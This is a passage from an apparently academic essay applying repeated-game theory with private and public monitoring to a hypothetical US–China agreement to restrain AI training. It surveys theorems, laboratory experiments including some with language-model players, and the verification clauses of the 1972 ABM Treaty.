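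Folk theorems describe what happens as players become extremely patient, but a real government has a fixed degree of patience. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a limit on how strong the players' incentives can be, given their patience, the precision of their monitoring and the variability of their payoffs. The limit holds for both public and private monitoring, so no strategy can make up for evidence that is too weak for the players' patience. None of these theorems predicts that states will cooperate. Racing in every period is always an equilibrium of the running example, and two governments that could not communicate would need some other way to settle on the same alternative.

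### The discount factor has to be known exactly

The 6.5 percent figure is right only if Washington's discount factor is 0.9. If it were 0.89, Beijing would have to respond with a probability of 7.3 percent to keep Washington indifferent between racing and restraint, and at 6.5 percent Washington would always race. If it were 0.91, the right figure would be 5.8 percent, and at 6.5 percent Washington would show restraint after every report, including alarms, so Beijing could race without fear of punishment.

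*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) shows that this fragility is general. It studies equilibria whose strategies remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. In the prisoner's dilemma, when private signals are independent and every signal is always possible, the only such equilibrium outcome is for both players to defect in every period.

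The proof relies on the fact that, with independent signals, cooperation requires a player to be indifferent at some point between two actions. The difference between the total payoffs of those actions is a sum of terms, one for today and one for each later period, weighted by powers of the discount factor. If the sum is zero over a range of discount factors, every term must be zero, including today's. But in the running example, racing today always gains 0.5, so the player can be indifferent only at isolated discount factors.

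Cavounidis and colleagues point out that a country is a group of people who differ in patience, and that all of them can accept a robust equilibrium of the kind they study if they are patient enough. Such agreement is impossible under the 6.5 percent rule. A finance minister with a discount factor of 0.89 would want to race regardless of the intelligence, and a foreign minister at 0.91 would want to restrain regardless of it. But with shared reports, grim trigger works at every discount factor above about 0.38, so the ministers need not agree on how much the future matters.

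The theorem relies on strong assumptions. States might adjust their strategies as their patience changes. Cavounidis and colleagues also describe exact independence as a special case, though two rival intelligence services may come close to it.

### Indifference and purification

Another objection is that an indifferent player has no reason to choose the required odds. The usual defence of randomized strategies comes from John Harsanyi, who showed in 1973 that a player who appears to randomize may be reacting to small private changes in its own payoffs. Economists call this purification. For a government, these changes might come from domestic politics. A bad week in the legislature could tip it towards racing, and the decision would look random to outsiders.

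This defence has a problem when applied to simple belief-free strategies. They require Washington to race more often after an alarm than after a clean report, but leave it indifferent between racing and restraint in both cases. A small political shock should therefore lead it to race equally often after either report.

In *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2004) examined Ely and Välimäki's one-period-memory strategies in a version of the game where players see each other's actions. They added small private shocks to the payoffs and found that, for almost all kinds of shock, no equilibrium with one-period memory comes close to the original strategies. But purification succeeds if players can condition on the entire past. This answers the objection in principle, but it gives up the simplicity that made the strategies attractive.

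Purification can also rule out cooperation altogether in related games. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) studies a game in which players can erase signals from their own records. According to the paper, no purifiable equilibrium supports any cooperation if, for one of the players, cooperating lowers the payoff by no more when the opponent cooperates than when the opponent defects. The running payoffs meet that condition, since restraint lowers a state's payoff by 0.5 whether or not its rival shows restraint. However, states cannot erase what a rival's intelligence service has collected.

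The belief-based approach does better here. Heller notes that the equilibria of Bhaskar and Obara can be purified simply, because an alarm in them changes what a player expects. Kandori offers a compromise, the weakly belief-free equilibrium, in which a player needs to estimate only the other player's most recent signal. His example gives players a strict reason to follow their strategies and outperforms the fully belief-free equilibria of the same game, but Heller observes that the example depends on sufficient correlation between the players' signals.

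### Drift towards racing

Heller's own objection concerns stability. He imagines a large population whose members meet in pairs and gradually copy whichever strategy earns the most. He asks whether a different strategy, tried by a few members, would die out if everyone else followed a belief-free one.

In the running example, the 6.5 percent rule does not survive the arrival of newcomers that always race. A newcomer gets 0.97 against a follower of the rule, the same as another follower would. Against another newcomer it gets 0, while a follower gets −0.32 against a newcomer. Always racing therefore never does worse than following the rule and sometimes does better, so it spreads until everyone races. It is then stable, because anyone who tries restraint alone does worse. Heller proves that in the prisoner's dilemma every belief-free equilibrium except permanent defection fails this test,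 and sketches a proof that the Bhaskar–Obara equilibria fail it too.

The objection has some bearing on two governments, even though they are not a large population and can foresee where imitation would lead. Leaders and doctrines change, and a new administration that decided to race under the 6.5 percent rule would expect to lose nothing by it. Nothing in the agreement would push it back to cooperating. Heller leaves open whether some other mechanism could sustain stable cooperation with independent private signals. The stable cooperation he finds in the literature relies on correlated signals or on communication.

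### Could a government retaliate by lottery?

In *Plausible Cooperation* (2015), Olivier Compte and Andrew Postlewaite object that equilibria under private monitoring often seem unrealistically complex. They propose a model in which players sort their experience into a few mental states and choose among a small set of simple rules, whose performance they could learn from experience. The 6.5 percent rule is simple in that sense because it has two modes and one number. The difficulty is finding that number and having a reason to obey it.

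A cabinet is unlikely to decide at random whether to break an arms agreement. It might not have to, since the other side's uncertainty is what matters, and a divided government can be unpredictable without trying. But the probability of retaliation would have to rise by the right amount after an alarm, and political confusion isn't calibrated to produce that increase.

The rival also could not check the odds of acting on an alarm. If both states comply, Beijing gets a false alarm once in 20 periods and acts on one in 15 of those, so Washington would see a retaliation about once in 300 periods. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) studies an easier version of this problem, in which players agree to randomize and can see each other's actions but not the randomization behind them. In that version, sufficiently patient players can enforce the agreed odds by running statistical tests on the record of actions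 before they punish. With only one retaliation every 300 periods, Washington would have almost no data to test.

A government could replace the lottery with a measured response, such as slightly exceeding the computing cap after every alarm. If payoffs rise in proportion to the excess, this could deter the rival about as well as a small chance of full racing, and officials would find it easier to explain. But they would still have no reason to carry it out, because the country would do equally well by ignoring the alarm.

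Real governments may retaliate anyway, out of anger, out of concern for their reputation, or because the legislature demands it. Such motives could make a threat believable without the exact indifference that the models require. They would also change the payoffs. A government that enjoys punishing or fears looking weak may respond to much more than 6.5 percent of false alarms.

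## Theory: correlated evidence and the exchange of reports

The agreements in the last section work even if neither government knows what the other has seen, but they depend on exact odds of retaliation that nobody can check. Agreements would be simpler if each government had a better idea of the other's evidence. This could happen because the two already see much the same things, or because they tell each other what they have found.

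### How sure Washington has to be

Suppose that both states follow grim trigger and Washington receives an alarm. Let s be the probability that Beijing saw the same alarm and will act on it. The payoffs worked out earlier for grim trigger give Washington these totals:

- Retaliating: 1.57 × (1 − s)
- Ignoring the alarm: 5.56 × (1 − s) − 0.52 × s

Retaliating and holding back have equal expected payoffs when 3.99 × (1 − s) = 0.52 × s, where s is the probability that Beijing is racing. This gives the 88 percent threshold used earlier. The threshold is high because retaliating loses 3.99 if Beijing is still showing restraint, while holding back loses only 0.52 if Beijing is already racing.

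The 88 percent figure is an approximation, because the totals assume that each government reads only the report on its rival and that the errors are independent. If both governments read nearly identical copies of both reports, an intact agreement is worth 5.33 instead of 5.56, but the break-even belief is still 88 percent. That calculation leaves out the rare periods in which the copies differ. The break-even belief depends more on how patient the governments are. At a discount factor of 0.99, Washington would have to be 94 percent sure.

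After a first-period alarm, Washington was only 5 percent sure with independent evidence, but it would be 90 percent sure with the almost-public evidence in the opening table. Correlated errors can therefore make the threat believable on the day of the alarm, but only barely.

### Old evidence and recent evidence

Grim trigger also requires Washington to keep racing whatever later reports show, and this is harder to justify. Suppose Washington was 90 percent sure that Beijing shared its alarm, started racing, and then received two clean reports, one on each state. The report on Washington must have missed its racing. If Beijing was racing too, the report on Beijing must also have been wrong. Two clean reports are therefore 19 times as likely if Beijing restrained (4.75 percent against 0.25 percent), and Washington's belief that Beijing is racing falls from 90 to 32 percent. Beijing has probably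 seen the same clean reports and will go on restraining. Washington would now do better to restrain than to keep racing as grim trigger requires.

Closer agreement between the two governments' evidence only postpones the problem. If Washington had been 99.9 percent sure at first, two clean periods in a row would have changed its mind. *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 1999) showed that a simple strategy can be an equilibrium under public monitoring but not under private monitoring, however close to public the private monitoring is.

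The alternative is a rule with bounded recall, under which only the last few signals affect a player's action. For example, each state could race for one period if its latest reports contain an alarm, and restrain otherwise. With public evidence this is worth 0.54 per period, about the same as grim trigger, because two racing states nearly always set off another alarm. To race, Washington has to be 93 percent sure that Beijing saw the alarm, a little more than before, because holding back now has some chance of returning both states to restraint. But if the two states' evidence agrees that closely, both have reason to follow the rule after any history, since only the latest reports affect either state's next move.

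Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, proved both halves of this in general. An equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by deviating. Any strict equilibrium with bounded recall survives almost-public monitoring, provided the players' signals agree closely enough. Strict equilibria in which early signals can matter forever typically fail once the private signals are varied enough. The variety matters because intelligence produces many kinds of clean report, and some may suggest that a rival is still restraining itself even when clean reports as a whole do not.

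It isn't known how much cooperation bounded recall rules out. Mailath and Morris cite work showing that one version of the restriction drastically shrinks what players can achieve in some prisoner's dilemmas. But *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring, Second Version* proves that the folk theorem for perfect monitoring still holds with bounded recall. Neither result applies to the randomized strategies in the last section.

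For governments, bounded recall would mean no longer acting on a suspicion after a set time. An AI agreement could, for example, allow governments to respond to an unresolved alarm within two years, but not later. But intelligence services keep their files much longer than that, and a president who reads an old file may find it hard to ignore.

### When two governments would see the same thing

Beijing already knows whether China has complied, but it also needs to know whether Washington is alarmed. Whether it can tell depends on the source of the alarm.

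If China builds a large data centre with its own power station, Beijing can expect American analysts to notice. Both governments can buy the same commercial satellite images and read the same company announcements and customs data. But they may interpret this evidence differently. An American analyst might mistake rows of cooling units for part of a forbidden training cluster, while a Chinese official who knows that the building serves a video-streaming company might never think it looks suspicious. Knowing the truth can make a false alarm harder to foresee. Written thresholds would help, such as a rule that any undeclared site drawing more than a stated number of megawatts counts as an alarm.

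An alarm that comes from one agent or one intercepted call is different, because the accused government may not know what caused it. Suppose an engineer in Shenzhen boasts on the phone about a training run that never happened. Washington intercepts the call and is alarmed, but Beijing doesn't know this. If Washington complains without giving details, Beijing still doesn't know whether the cause is a document, a phone call or a misread power bill. An innocent government therefore can't clear up the misunderstanding, and a guilty one with three hidden sites can't tell which of them may have been discovered.

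Washington, however, knows which kind of evidence it has. It could ignore the telephone call and credibly retaliate over the conspicuous building, where it can be fairly sure that Beijing expects a response. But if states retaliate only over conspicuous evidence, a state that wants to race will do so in ways that don't produce any.

### Why a government might hide an alarm

Now suppose that both governments announce their intelligence findings after each period, and that future conduct depends only on these announcements. Both hear the same announcements, so it is again common knowledge when punishment is due. Matsushima and Kandori (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, and Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, worked out how far this can restore cooperation.

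The difficulty is getting governments to report honestly. If an announced alarm sets off permanent racing, Washington gets 0 after announcing one. If it says "clean" instead, the agreement probably continues and is worth more than 5. Washington believes that Beijing complied, so it does not report the alarm. In *Informational Smallness and Private Monitoring in Repeated Games*, McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2005) make the same point about trigger strategies in general, that players will not reveal information that would bring punishment on everyone, including themselves. The original problem has returned, except that the government is now reluctant to report an alarm rather than to act on one.

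One solution is to ensure that a government's report never affects its own payoff. Suppose that an American alarm requires China to switch off some of its declared chips temporarily, which lowers China's payoff by 0.62 and leaves the United States' payoff unchanged. Racing gains China 0.5 now but raises the chance of this penalty next period from 5 to 95 percent. The expected extra loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.62 ≈ 0.5, so the penalty is just large enough to deter racing. China would accept it even after a false alarm, because a refusal would be visible and could end an agreement worth far more than 0.62. If the same rule applies to the United States, a state that complies is penalized for false alarms in 5 percent of periods and gets 0.97 per period. This equals the value of the belief-free agreement, and neither government has to decide at random whether to retaliate.

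Under this scheme, Washington is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2023), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, observe that truth-telling in the work of Matsushima and Kandori rests on the same indifference. That work assumes that, for any pair of players, the other players' signals are enough to detect a deviation by either one and identify which of the two deviated. Two states alone cannot meet this condition because there are no other players to receive signals.

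### Why delay helps

Compte found that players can reduce the losses from deterrence by waiting to reveal their observations. The running example shows how this works, but the states must be more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99.

Suppose that the governments exchange reports every two periods, and that a state is penalized only if both reports on it are alarms. This happens to a compliant state once in 400 exchanges. Racing in one of the two periods raises the probability of a penalty from 0.25 to 4.75 percent, so the penalty has to be about 11.3 to deter it. This penalty is heavy, but a compliant state incurs it so rarely that its expected loss is about 0.028 per pair of periods. That is half the loss from exchanging reports every period, which would be 0.028 per period. Longer delays reduce the loss further if the states are patient enough. At a discount factor of 0.9, however,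 the two-period penalty would have to be about 13.7, which is more than the whole agreement is worth.

The reports have to stay secret until the exchange. If Washington announced a clean report after the first period, Beijing would know that it could no longer be penalized for that pair of periods, so it would be free to race in the second.

With at least three players, Compte obtains a folk theorem in which the threat is a return to the one-shot equilibrium. There is no similar result for two players, but they can almost always come close to an efficient outcome. Delay might also suit intelligence services, since an old intercept usually reveals less than a fresh one. But delay has the same drawback as long reviews, and a lead that a state gains by racing in the meantime may be hard to reverse.

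### Checking reports against each other

Another way to get honest reports is to compare them. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, give an example that uses the running payoffs, doubled. Each player sees one of two readings, and each reading comes up half the time whatever the players do, so a single reading is no evidence of what anyone did. Their actions affect only how often the readings match. The table assumes that the readings differ 2 percent of the time under restraint.

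| | Readings match | Readings differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Both restrain** | 98% | 2% |
| **Either or both race** | 50% | 50% |

Without communication, both players race in every period, however patient they are. With communication, they can announce their readings simultaneously and restrain as long as every past pair of announcements has matched. A player that restrained has good reason to report honestly, because a false reading will almost certainly cause a mismatch. A player that raced faces a 50 percent chance of a mismatch whatever it announces. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agreement is worth 0.85 per period.

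Awaya and Krishna also show when communication is necessary. Without it, a rival can punish racing only to the extent that racing changes what the rival sees. In the running example, their formula caps the punishment at 24.3 times the change in the probability of an alarm. A state that switches to permanent racing gains 0.5 in each period when it would otherwise have restrained. If racing raised the chance of an alarm only from 5 to 6 percent, the cap would be 0.243, and neither state could restrain more than about half the time under any agreement without communication. A well-hidden training run might leave traces this faint. Sugaya's folk theorem doesn't contradict this, because the discount factor is fixed here.

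Communication doesn't help with every kind of evidence. In another of their examples, the readings match reliably only when both players race. A player can therefore race, announce a random reading, and leave exactly the same statistical record as if it had shown restraint.

Reports from two national intelligence services would be hard to compare in this way, because they concern different countries and their errors are probably independent. An AI agreement would need two measurements of the same thing. For example, the host of a declared data centre could publish its hourly power use while the other side published its own remote estimate. To falsify its figures, the host would have to match an estimate it had not seen, so its ignorance of what its rival saw would now help the agreement. But the host could still publish the true figures and lie about what the chips were computing.

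### Two rivals and no third party

Under the penalty scheme, Washington will report truthfully only if it has no stake in the penalty. Rivals in a technological race are unlikely to be neutral about each other's losses. If Washington regards any Chinese setback as an American gain, it will report an alarm every time. China then incurs the penalty whether or not it complies, so it has no reason to comply. If the penalty even slightly hurts American companies that do business in China, Washington will never report an alarm.

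Larger groups have better options for encouraging honest reports. McLean and colleagues consider a setting in which a fixed rule combines the players' announcements into one public verdict. A player has little to gain from lying if its announcement rarely changes the verdict, and small punishments for reports that fit badly with the others can remove any remaining temptation. This approach suits cases where several states watch the same program. With only two states, each announcement may change the verdict too often for the approach to work, even if the evidence is almost public.

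The 2023 paper by McLean and colleagues requires that every player lose at least a fixed amount by deviating, rather than merely be indifferent, whether it deviates in its actions or in any message that affects later play. Their folk theorem achieves this under certain conditions, one of which fails in the running example. To support Washington's best outcome, in which the United States races and China restrains, the theorem requires that China's cheating be detectable without Washington's message, but the only other message is China's own. Two states may still be able to cooperate with strict incentives, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them the full range of agreements.

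*The Nash-threats folk theorem with communication and approximate common knowledge* (2007) covers two players if their information is almost public. It describes the two-player case as harder because there are no third parties whose reports can be compared. For two rivals, then, exchanging reports works best when their evidence already nearly agrees. It is least dependable when the evidence comes from a lone agent or a single intercept and only one side has it.

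Reports can also endanger sources. In the running example, a government has to say only "alarm" or "clean", not reveal the contents of a file, but even that one word can help a cheat. If a state with a hidden training site hears "clean", it learns that the site is probably safe. If it hears "alarm", it can move the work, change the staff or feed different stories to different officials, and see which change makes the alarms stop. Over several rounds, this could lead it to the source. None of these models includes the risk of losing a source, because their players keep receiving signals whatever anyone announces.

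Timing is another practical problem. Aoyagi (2005) notes that the first models of communication assume public and simultaneous reports. If Beijing could hear Washington's reading first, it could repeat it, and the match would not be evidence that Beijing had reported honestly. Two governments could exchange sealed reports and open them together, or deposit them with an international inspectorate. They would need little trust in an inspectorate that only held the reports. If it also judged the contents, it would supply the missing third party, but both governments would have to accept it as neutral, and at least one would have to show it real intelligence.

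## Laboratory experiments on public and private monitoring

Theory suggests that people who see only private signals will struggle to cooperate unless they follow very unusual strategies. Economists have tested this by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma on computers. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability, called the continuation probability, which serves as the discount factor. Cooperating corresponds to restraint and defecting to racing, and a signal that the partner defected is an alarm.

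### The same game under three kinds of monitoring

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette ran the most direct test in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2019). They kept average payoffs fixed and changed only what the players could see. The details and figures here come from their 2015 working paper.

At New York University, 206 people took part: 66 with perfect monitoring, 68 with public monitoring and 72 with private monitoring. The continuation probability was 0.9. Players earned 42.2 points each on average when both cooperated and 19.8 when both defected. A lone defector earned 50.2 and the partner 11.8. On the scale of the American–Chinese game, these payoffs are 1, 0, 1.36 and −0.36, so defecting was slightly less tempting than in that game, and cooperating with a defector was slightly less harmful.

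In the two noisy treatments, the computer produced a signal about each player's action, and each signal had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong. Players saw both signals under public monitoring, but only the one about their partner under private monitoring. Each person played 9 to 22 games with changing partners and earned about $33. The cooperation rates in the table come from the last four games, when the players had some experience.

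| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation in the first round** | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| **Cooperation in all rounds** | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| **Cooperation after cooperating and seeing an alarm** | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| **Players who always defect (estimate)** | 31% | 19% | 27% |

People cooperated as often with private signals as with perfect information. Repetition seems to be the reason, since first-round cooperation under private monitoring was well above the rate predicted from earlier experiments for a single play with these payoffs. Partners also coordinated. After the first round, they chose the same action about 12 percentage points more often than if each had chosen independently.

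Shared signals may still make a difference. Overall cooperation was 12 points higher with public signals than with private ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but each treatment had only four sessions, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Even the highest of these cooperation rates would be poor for an arms agreement, because players still defected in 42 percent of their choices.

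### Estimating strategies from choices

A player's strategy is not directly visible, because it includes responses to events that never happened. Most of these experiments use a method that Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette published in 2011. The researcher lists some candidate strategies and works out what each would have done in every round, given what the player had seen. Players may make mistakes, so the method assumes that they follow their strategy only with probability β. If a strategy matches m of a player's n choices, the probability of those choices under it is

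βᵐ(1 − β)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

When β is 0.85, close to the estimate for private monitoring, a subject's 20 choices are about a thousand times as likely under a strategy that matches 18 of them as under one that matches 14. The researcher averages these probabilities over the candidate strategies, weighting each by its share of the population, and finds the shares and the β that make all subjects' choices most likely.

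When Dal Bó and Fréchette asked players directly for their strategies, the most popular ones were those the method had identified, which supports its use. But the method can find only strategies on the list, and it is less reliable at distinguishing strategies that differ only after a defection if hardly anyone defects.

Aoyagi and colleagues used 15 candidates. Under perfect monitoring, the most common cooperative strategies were tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, at 18 percent, and grim trigger at 12 percent. Both punish the first defection. Under private monitoring, grim trigger fell to 1 percent and two more patient strategies led:

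- **Sum2 (20 percent)** keeps a score that starts at 0, rises by one after a clean signal and falls by one after an alarm, within limits of −2 and 2. The player cooperates as long as the score is not negative.
- **Grim3 (10 percent)** defects for good, but only after three alarms in a row.

Under both kinds of noisy monitoring, about half of the players used lenient strategies, which can tolerate a single alarm, compared with a third under perfect monitoring. Strategies under noise were also more complex, in that they needed more separate modes. Players with public signals seemed more willing to resume cooperation after punishing, though the evidence for this is less clear.

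### Why the players did not ignore every alarm

The theoretical case for ignoring a first-round alarm depended on certainty that the partner had cooperated. But in the laboratory, 39 percent of players under private monitoring defected in the first round. The probability of a true alarm was therefore 0.39 × 0.9 ≈ 0.35, and the probability of a false one was 0.61 × 0.1 ≈ 0.06, so a player who saw an alarm could be 85 percent sure that the partner had defected.

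Suppose, for simplicity, that every partner either followed grim trigger or always defected. By the method used earlier for Washington, retaliation is worthwhile only if the chance that the partner will continue to cooperate is below 13 percent. After a first-round alarm, that chance is about 13 percent, so retaliating and ignoring the alarm are almost equally good. If the alarm follows one clean signal, the chance is 33 percent, and ignoring the alarm is better.

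Sum2 makes the same distinction, defecting after an alarm in the first round but cooperating after one that follows a clean signal. The players probably did not do this arithmetic, but they could have learned something like it from playing a dozen games.

Sekiguchi's equilibrium used the same effect, but in the laboratory nobody had to randomize. Aoyagi and colleagues point out that meeting someone from a population with different fixed strategies is like meeting a single partner who randomizes. Two governments that distrust each other would be in a similar position at the start of an agreement, but after years of clean reports they would give less weight to an alarm.

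### Players do not retaliate as belief-free strategies require

The simplest belief-free strategies require a specific gap between how often a player cooperates after a clean signal and after an alarm. In the running example, the gap was 41 percentage points with 5 percent of signals wrong, and it would be 93 points with 30 percent wrong. The gap must be larger when signals are less accurate because cheating then raises the chance of an alarm by less.

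In the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, the gap was smaller under noisy monitoring than under perfect monitoring, the opposite of the prediction. It was 35 points under perfect monitoring, 25 under public monitoring and 30 under private monitoring. The predicted gap was 29 points under perfect monitoring and 37 in both noisy treatments.

In *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2016) gave all players private signals that were right 90 percent of the time in one treatment and 60 percent in the other. Players retaliated more when the signals were accurate. They retaliated more than the equilibrium requires in that treatment, so cooperating earned much more than defecting. With the less accurate signals, they retaliated less than the equilibrium requires, and defecting earned much more.

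The second result matters more for hidden AI training, where the evidence may be weak. A government that treats weak evidence cautiously acts sensibly by most standards, but it may give its rival a reason to race.

The two experiments disagree about how people respond to a single alarm. Kayaba and colleagues estimate that about 70 percent of their players used generous tit-for-tat, which responds to the latest signal but only with some probability. In their view, people tolerate alarms because they respond at random, not because they are waiting for a second or third alarm. Their list of candidate strategies contained many randomized ones, whereas the list used to obtain the Sum2 result contained none, and this difference may explain part of the disagreement. Generous tit-for-tat has the form of a belief-free strategy, but the players did not respond with the probabilities an equilibrium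 requires, and the threat depends on those probabilities.

### How much noise cooperation can survive

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, varied the noise in a public signal. After each round, both players saw the same number, which tended to be higher when they cooperated, like a market price in a cartel. Games had an expected length of ten rounds. The five noise levels ranged from none to so much that the signal carried no information. In theory, cooperation was possible only at the three lowest levels.

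Cooperation fell as noise rose. It was below the theoretical maximum when noise was low and above it when noise was high. But at the high level where the signal still carried some information, people cooperated no more than in a game played only once, so repetition probably did not sustain their cooperation. With experience, players learned to cooperate more when noise was low and less when it was high. In all but one treatment, the best-fitting strategy was to cooperate if the latest number was above a single threshold.

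In the three-way comparison, people cooperated more with public signals that were wrong 10 percent of the time than with perfect information, perhaps because noise made them more forgiving of real defections too. But *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Evans and Sesmero, 2022) found that cooperation fell when players had to infer each other's actions from noisy payoffs.

### When shared or conclusive evidence helps

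Xu and Zheng (2024), in *Private monitoring revisited*, compared perfect, public and private signals under several sets of payoffs. Players were more likely to cooperate under public signals than under private ones only when cooperation was costly and brought little benefit. In those games, public signals also made players more lenient and forgiving.

This may explain why the gap between public and private signals was hard to establish in the New York experiment. Players who cooperated there gave their partner 3.8 points for each point they gave up. The ratio is 3 in the running example, and it would be much lower if racing were likely to produce a decisive lead. Xu and Zheng's result suggests that shared evidence would be most useful in an agreement that both governments were strongly tempted to break.

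Proof of cheating does not necessarily increase cooperation. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested the idea behind Awaya and Krishna's matching reports in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*. They analysed the choices of 136 people in Germany, with a continuation probability of 0.8 and signals that were wrong 20 percent of the time. Players earned 26 points each if both cooperated and 16 each if both defected, while a lone defector earned 34 and the partner 8. Partners could chat for two minutes before each game, and all signals were public.

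In one treatment, the two signals were always identical if both players had chosen the same action, and independent otherwise. If the signals differed, exactly one player had defected, so a player who had cooperated knew it was the other. When only one player defected, there was a 68 percent chance that the signals would differ. In the other treatment, the signals were always independent, so they never proved what either player had done. Full cooperation was an equilibrium in the first treatment, but the second narrowly failed to support any cooperative equilibrium based on public signals.

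More than half of the players with linked signals understood and used them, mostly by cooperating until the signals differed and then defecting permanently. Yet the group with linked signals cooperated no more than the other group. Proof of cheating set off many permanent punishments, while players with ambiguous signals gave each other the benefit of the doubt. Players could not talk again once a game had begun, so a pair that stopped cooperating had no easy way to resume. An AI agreement that produced conclusive evidence would need a procedure for returning to restraint after a proven breach.

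### What talking adds

In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) combined the three kinds of monitoring with three levels of communication: no chat, free chat before the first round, and free chat before every round. Their 2018 working paper reports results for 458 people in Germany. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8, and 10 percent of signals were wrong. Average payoffs were 27 for mutual cooperation, 19 for mutual defection, and 35 for a lone defector, whose partner got 3. A cheated player therefore lost much more, relative to the gains from cooperation, than in the New York experiment.

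The table shows how often players with private signals cooperated in the last three of their seven games.

| | No chat | Chat before the first round | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In the first round** | 43% | 96% | 98% |
| **After cooperating and seeing an alarm** | 43% | 59% | 73% |
| **After defecting and seeing an alarm** | 4% | 7% | 37% |

A single chat was enough to start cooperation, but when signals were noisy, cooperation did not last unless players could keep chatting. Across all seven games, cooperation under private monitoring fell by 35 percentage points over eleven rounds if players had chatted only at the start, and by less than one point if they could chat before every round. Under perfect monitoring, cooperation fell by only 10 points after a single chat.

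Many players with private signals used the chat to tell their partner truthfully what they had seen, even though they could have hidden an alarm to avoid starting a punishment. People who talk to each other may be able to treat an alarm as a problem to clear up, so that reporting it does them less harm.

Under private monitoring without chat, an estimated 52 percent of players followed a strategy of permanent defection. Theorists designed belief-free equilibrium strategies for this situation, but the one that Dvorak and Fehrler included among their candidates had an estimated share of zero. Its share was 16 percent when players could chat before every round.

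Reports in these chats were free, whereas a government that reveals an alarm may lose a source. *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Kamei and Nesterov, 2024) examined costly reports in groups whose members kept changing partners. The cost strongly discouraged people from reporting a partner's behavior. When a report went only to that partner's next partner, groups failed to establish strong cooperation. People reported more often when their reports went into a public record that all future partners could check, and cooperation grew as reports accumulated. The setting is closer to a treaty with many members than to two rivals, but it suggests that a government will be more willing to risk a source by disclosing information if that information remains useful to others.

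### Language models as players

Governments may come to rely on AI systems for advice on how to respond to an alarm. Experiments with language models have begun to show how such advice might differ from a person's. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or with another person. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8. Each player earned 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player nothing. People cooperated with the model 49 percent of the time without chat, 84 percent after one chat and 85 percent when they could chat before every round.

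GPT-5.2 usually opened by cooperating and seldom defected first, but once a partner defected, it punished for longer than people did. The players saw every action without error, so these punishments all followed real defections. With noisy signals, the same behavior would prolong the damage from a false alarm. The human players almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time, so a threat to retaliate may not be very reliable even when the evidence is perfect.

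*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports a tournament in which language models faced 240 classical strategies. The models did at least as well as the best of these strategies, such as tit-for-tat, but adapted less well than people when conditions changed.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models in a game where players must be unpredictable. With an external random number generator, the models followed prescribed odds closely. When they had to choose the odds themselves, they did not reliably find the equilibrium, and an opponent could exploit most of them. An AI adviser with such a generator could probably retaliate at exact odds, as the 6.5 percent rule from the belief-free agreement requires, but someone else might have to supply them.

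Language models could also exchange reports about each other. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes a game in which an agent can help another at a cost, and the recipient then tells the whole group what happened. If the reports are truthful, cooperation can be an equilibrium when the discount factor is at least the cost of helping divided by its benefit. With the payoffs from the running example, this threshold is one third, the same as under perfect monitoring. Rival governments would have more reason to send false reports.

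### How two governments differ from two players

The players knew how often their signals were wrong. In the New York experiment, they also saw the full record of actions and signals after each game, so they could learn how far to trust an alarm. An intelligence service doesn't know its error rate for detecting hidden AI training runs, and it may never find out whether a past alarm was false. Without that rate, a government can't calculate the probability that its rival cheated, and officials who disagree about the rate will disagree about whether to respond.

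Leniency also cost players little. A New York player who cooperated while the partner defected earned about 30 points less than under mutual cooperation, a loss of 23 cents at the usual exchange rate. A government that overlooks a true alarm might lose a lead in a technology it considers vital to its security. It also has to persuade ministers, generals and legislators to wait, whereas each player decided alone. But governments can investigate an alarm before they respond, while players with private signals had to act on whatever the computer showed them.

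The largest difference is that players could not control the evidence. In New York, defecting always raised the chance of an alarm from 10 to 90 percent. A state that intends to race can bring that chance much closer to the false-alarm rate by spreading its chips over several sites or disguising a training run as ordinary commercial work. It can also plant false evidence, for instance to make its rival distrust a good source. The treatment with signals that were right only 60 percent of the time comes closest to successful concealment, and its players retaliated so weakly that cheating remained profitable.

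## The treaty record: protected satellites and bans on concealment

Unlike laboratory players, who could not hide their choices from the computer, a government can hide a missile or a data centre. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem when they first agreed to limit nuclear weapons in 1972. Moscow would not admit foreign inspectors, so each side had to rely on its own satellites, radars and listening posts. The treaties let each side keep that evidence private and gave it legal protection.

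### Three promises

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, limited defences against long-range missiles. In Article XII the two sides made three linked promises:

- Each will use its national technical means to check compliance, in keeping with international law.
- Neither will interfere with the other's means when the other uses them in this way.
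- Neither will use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede them.

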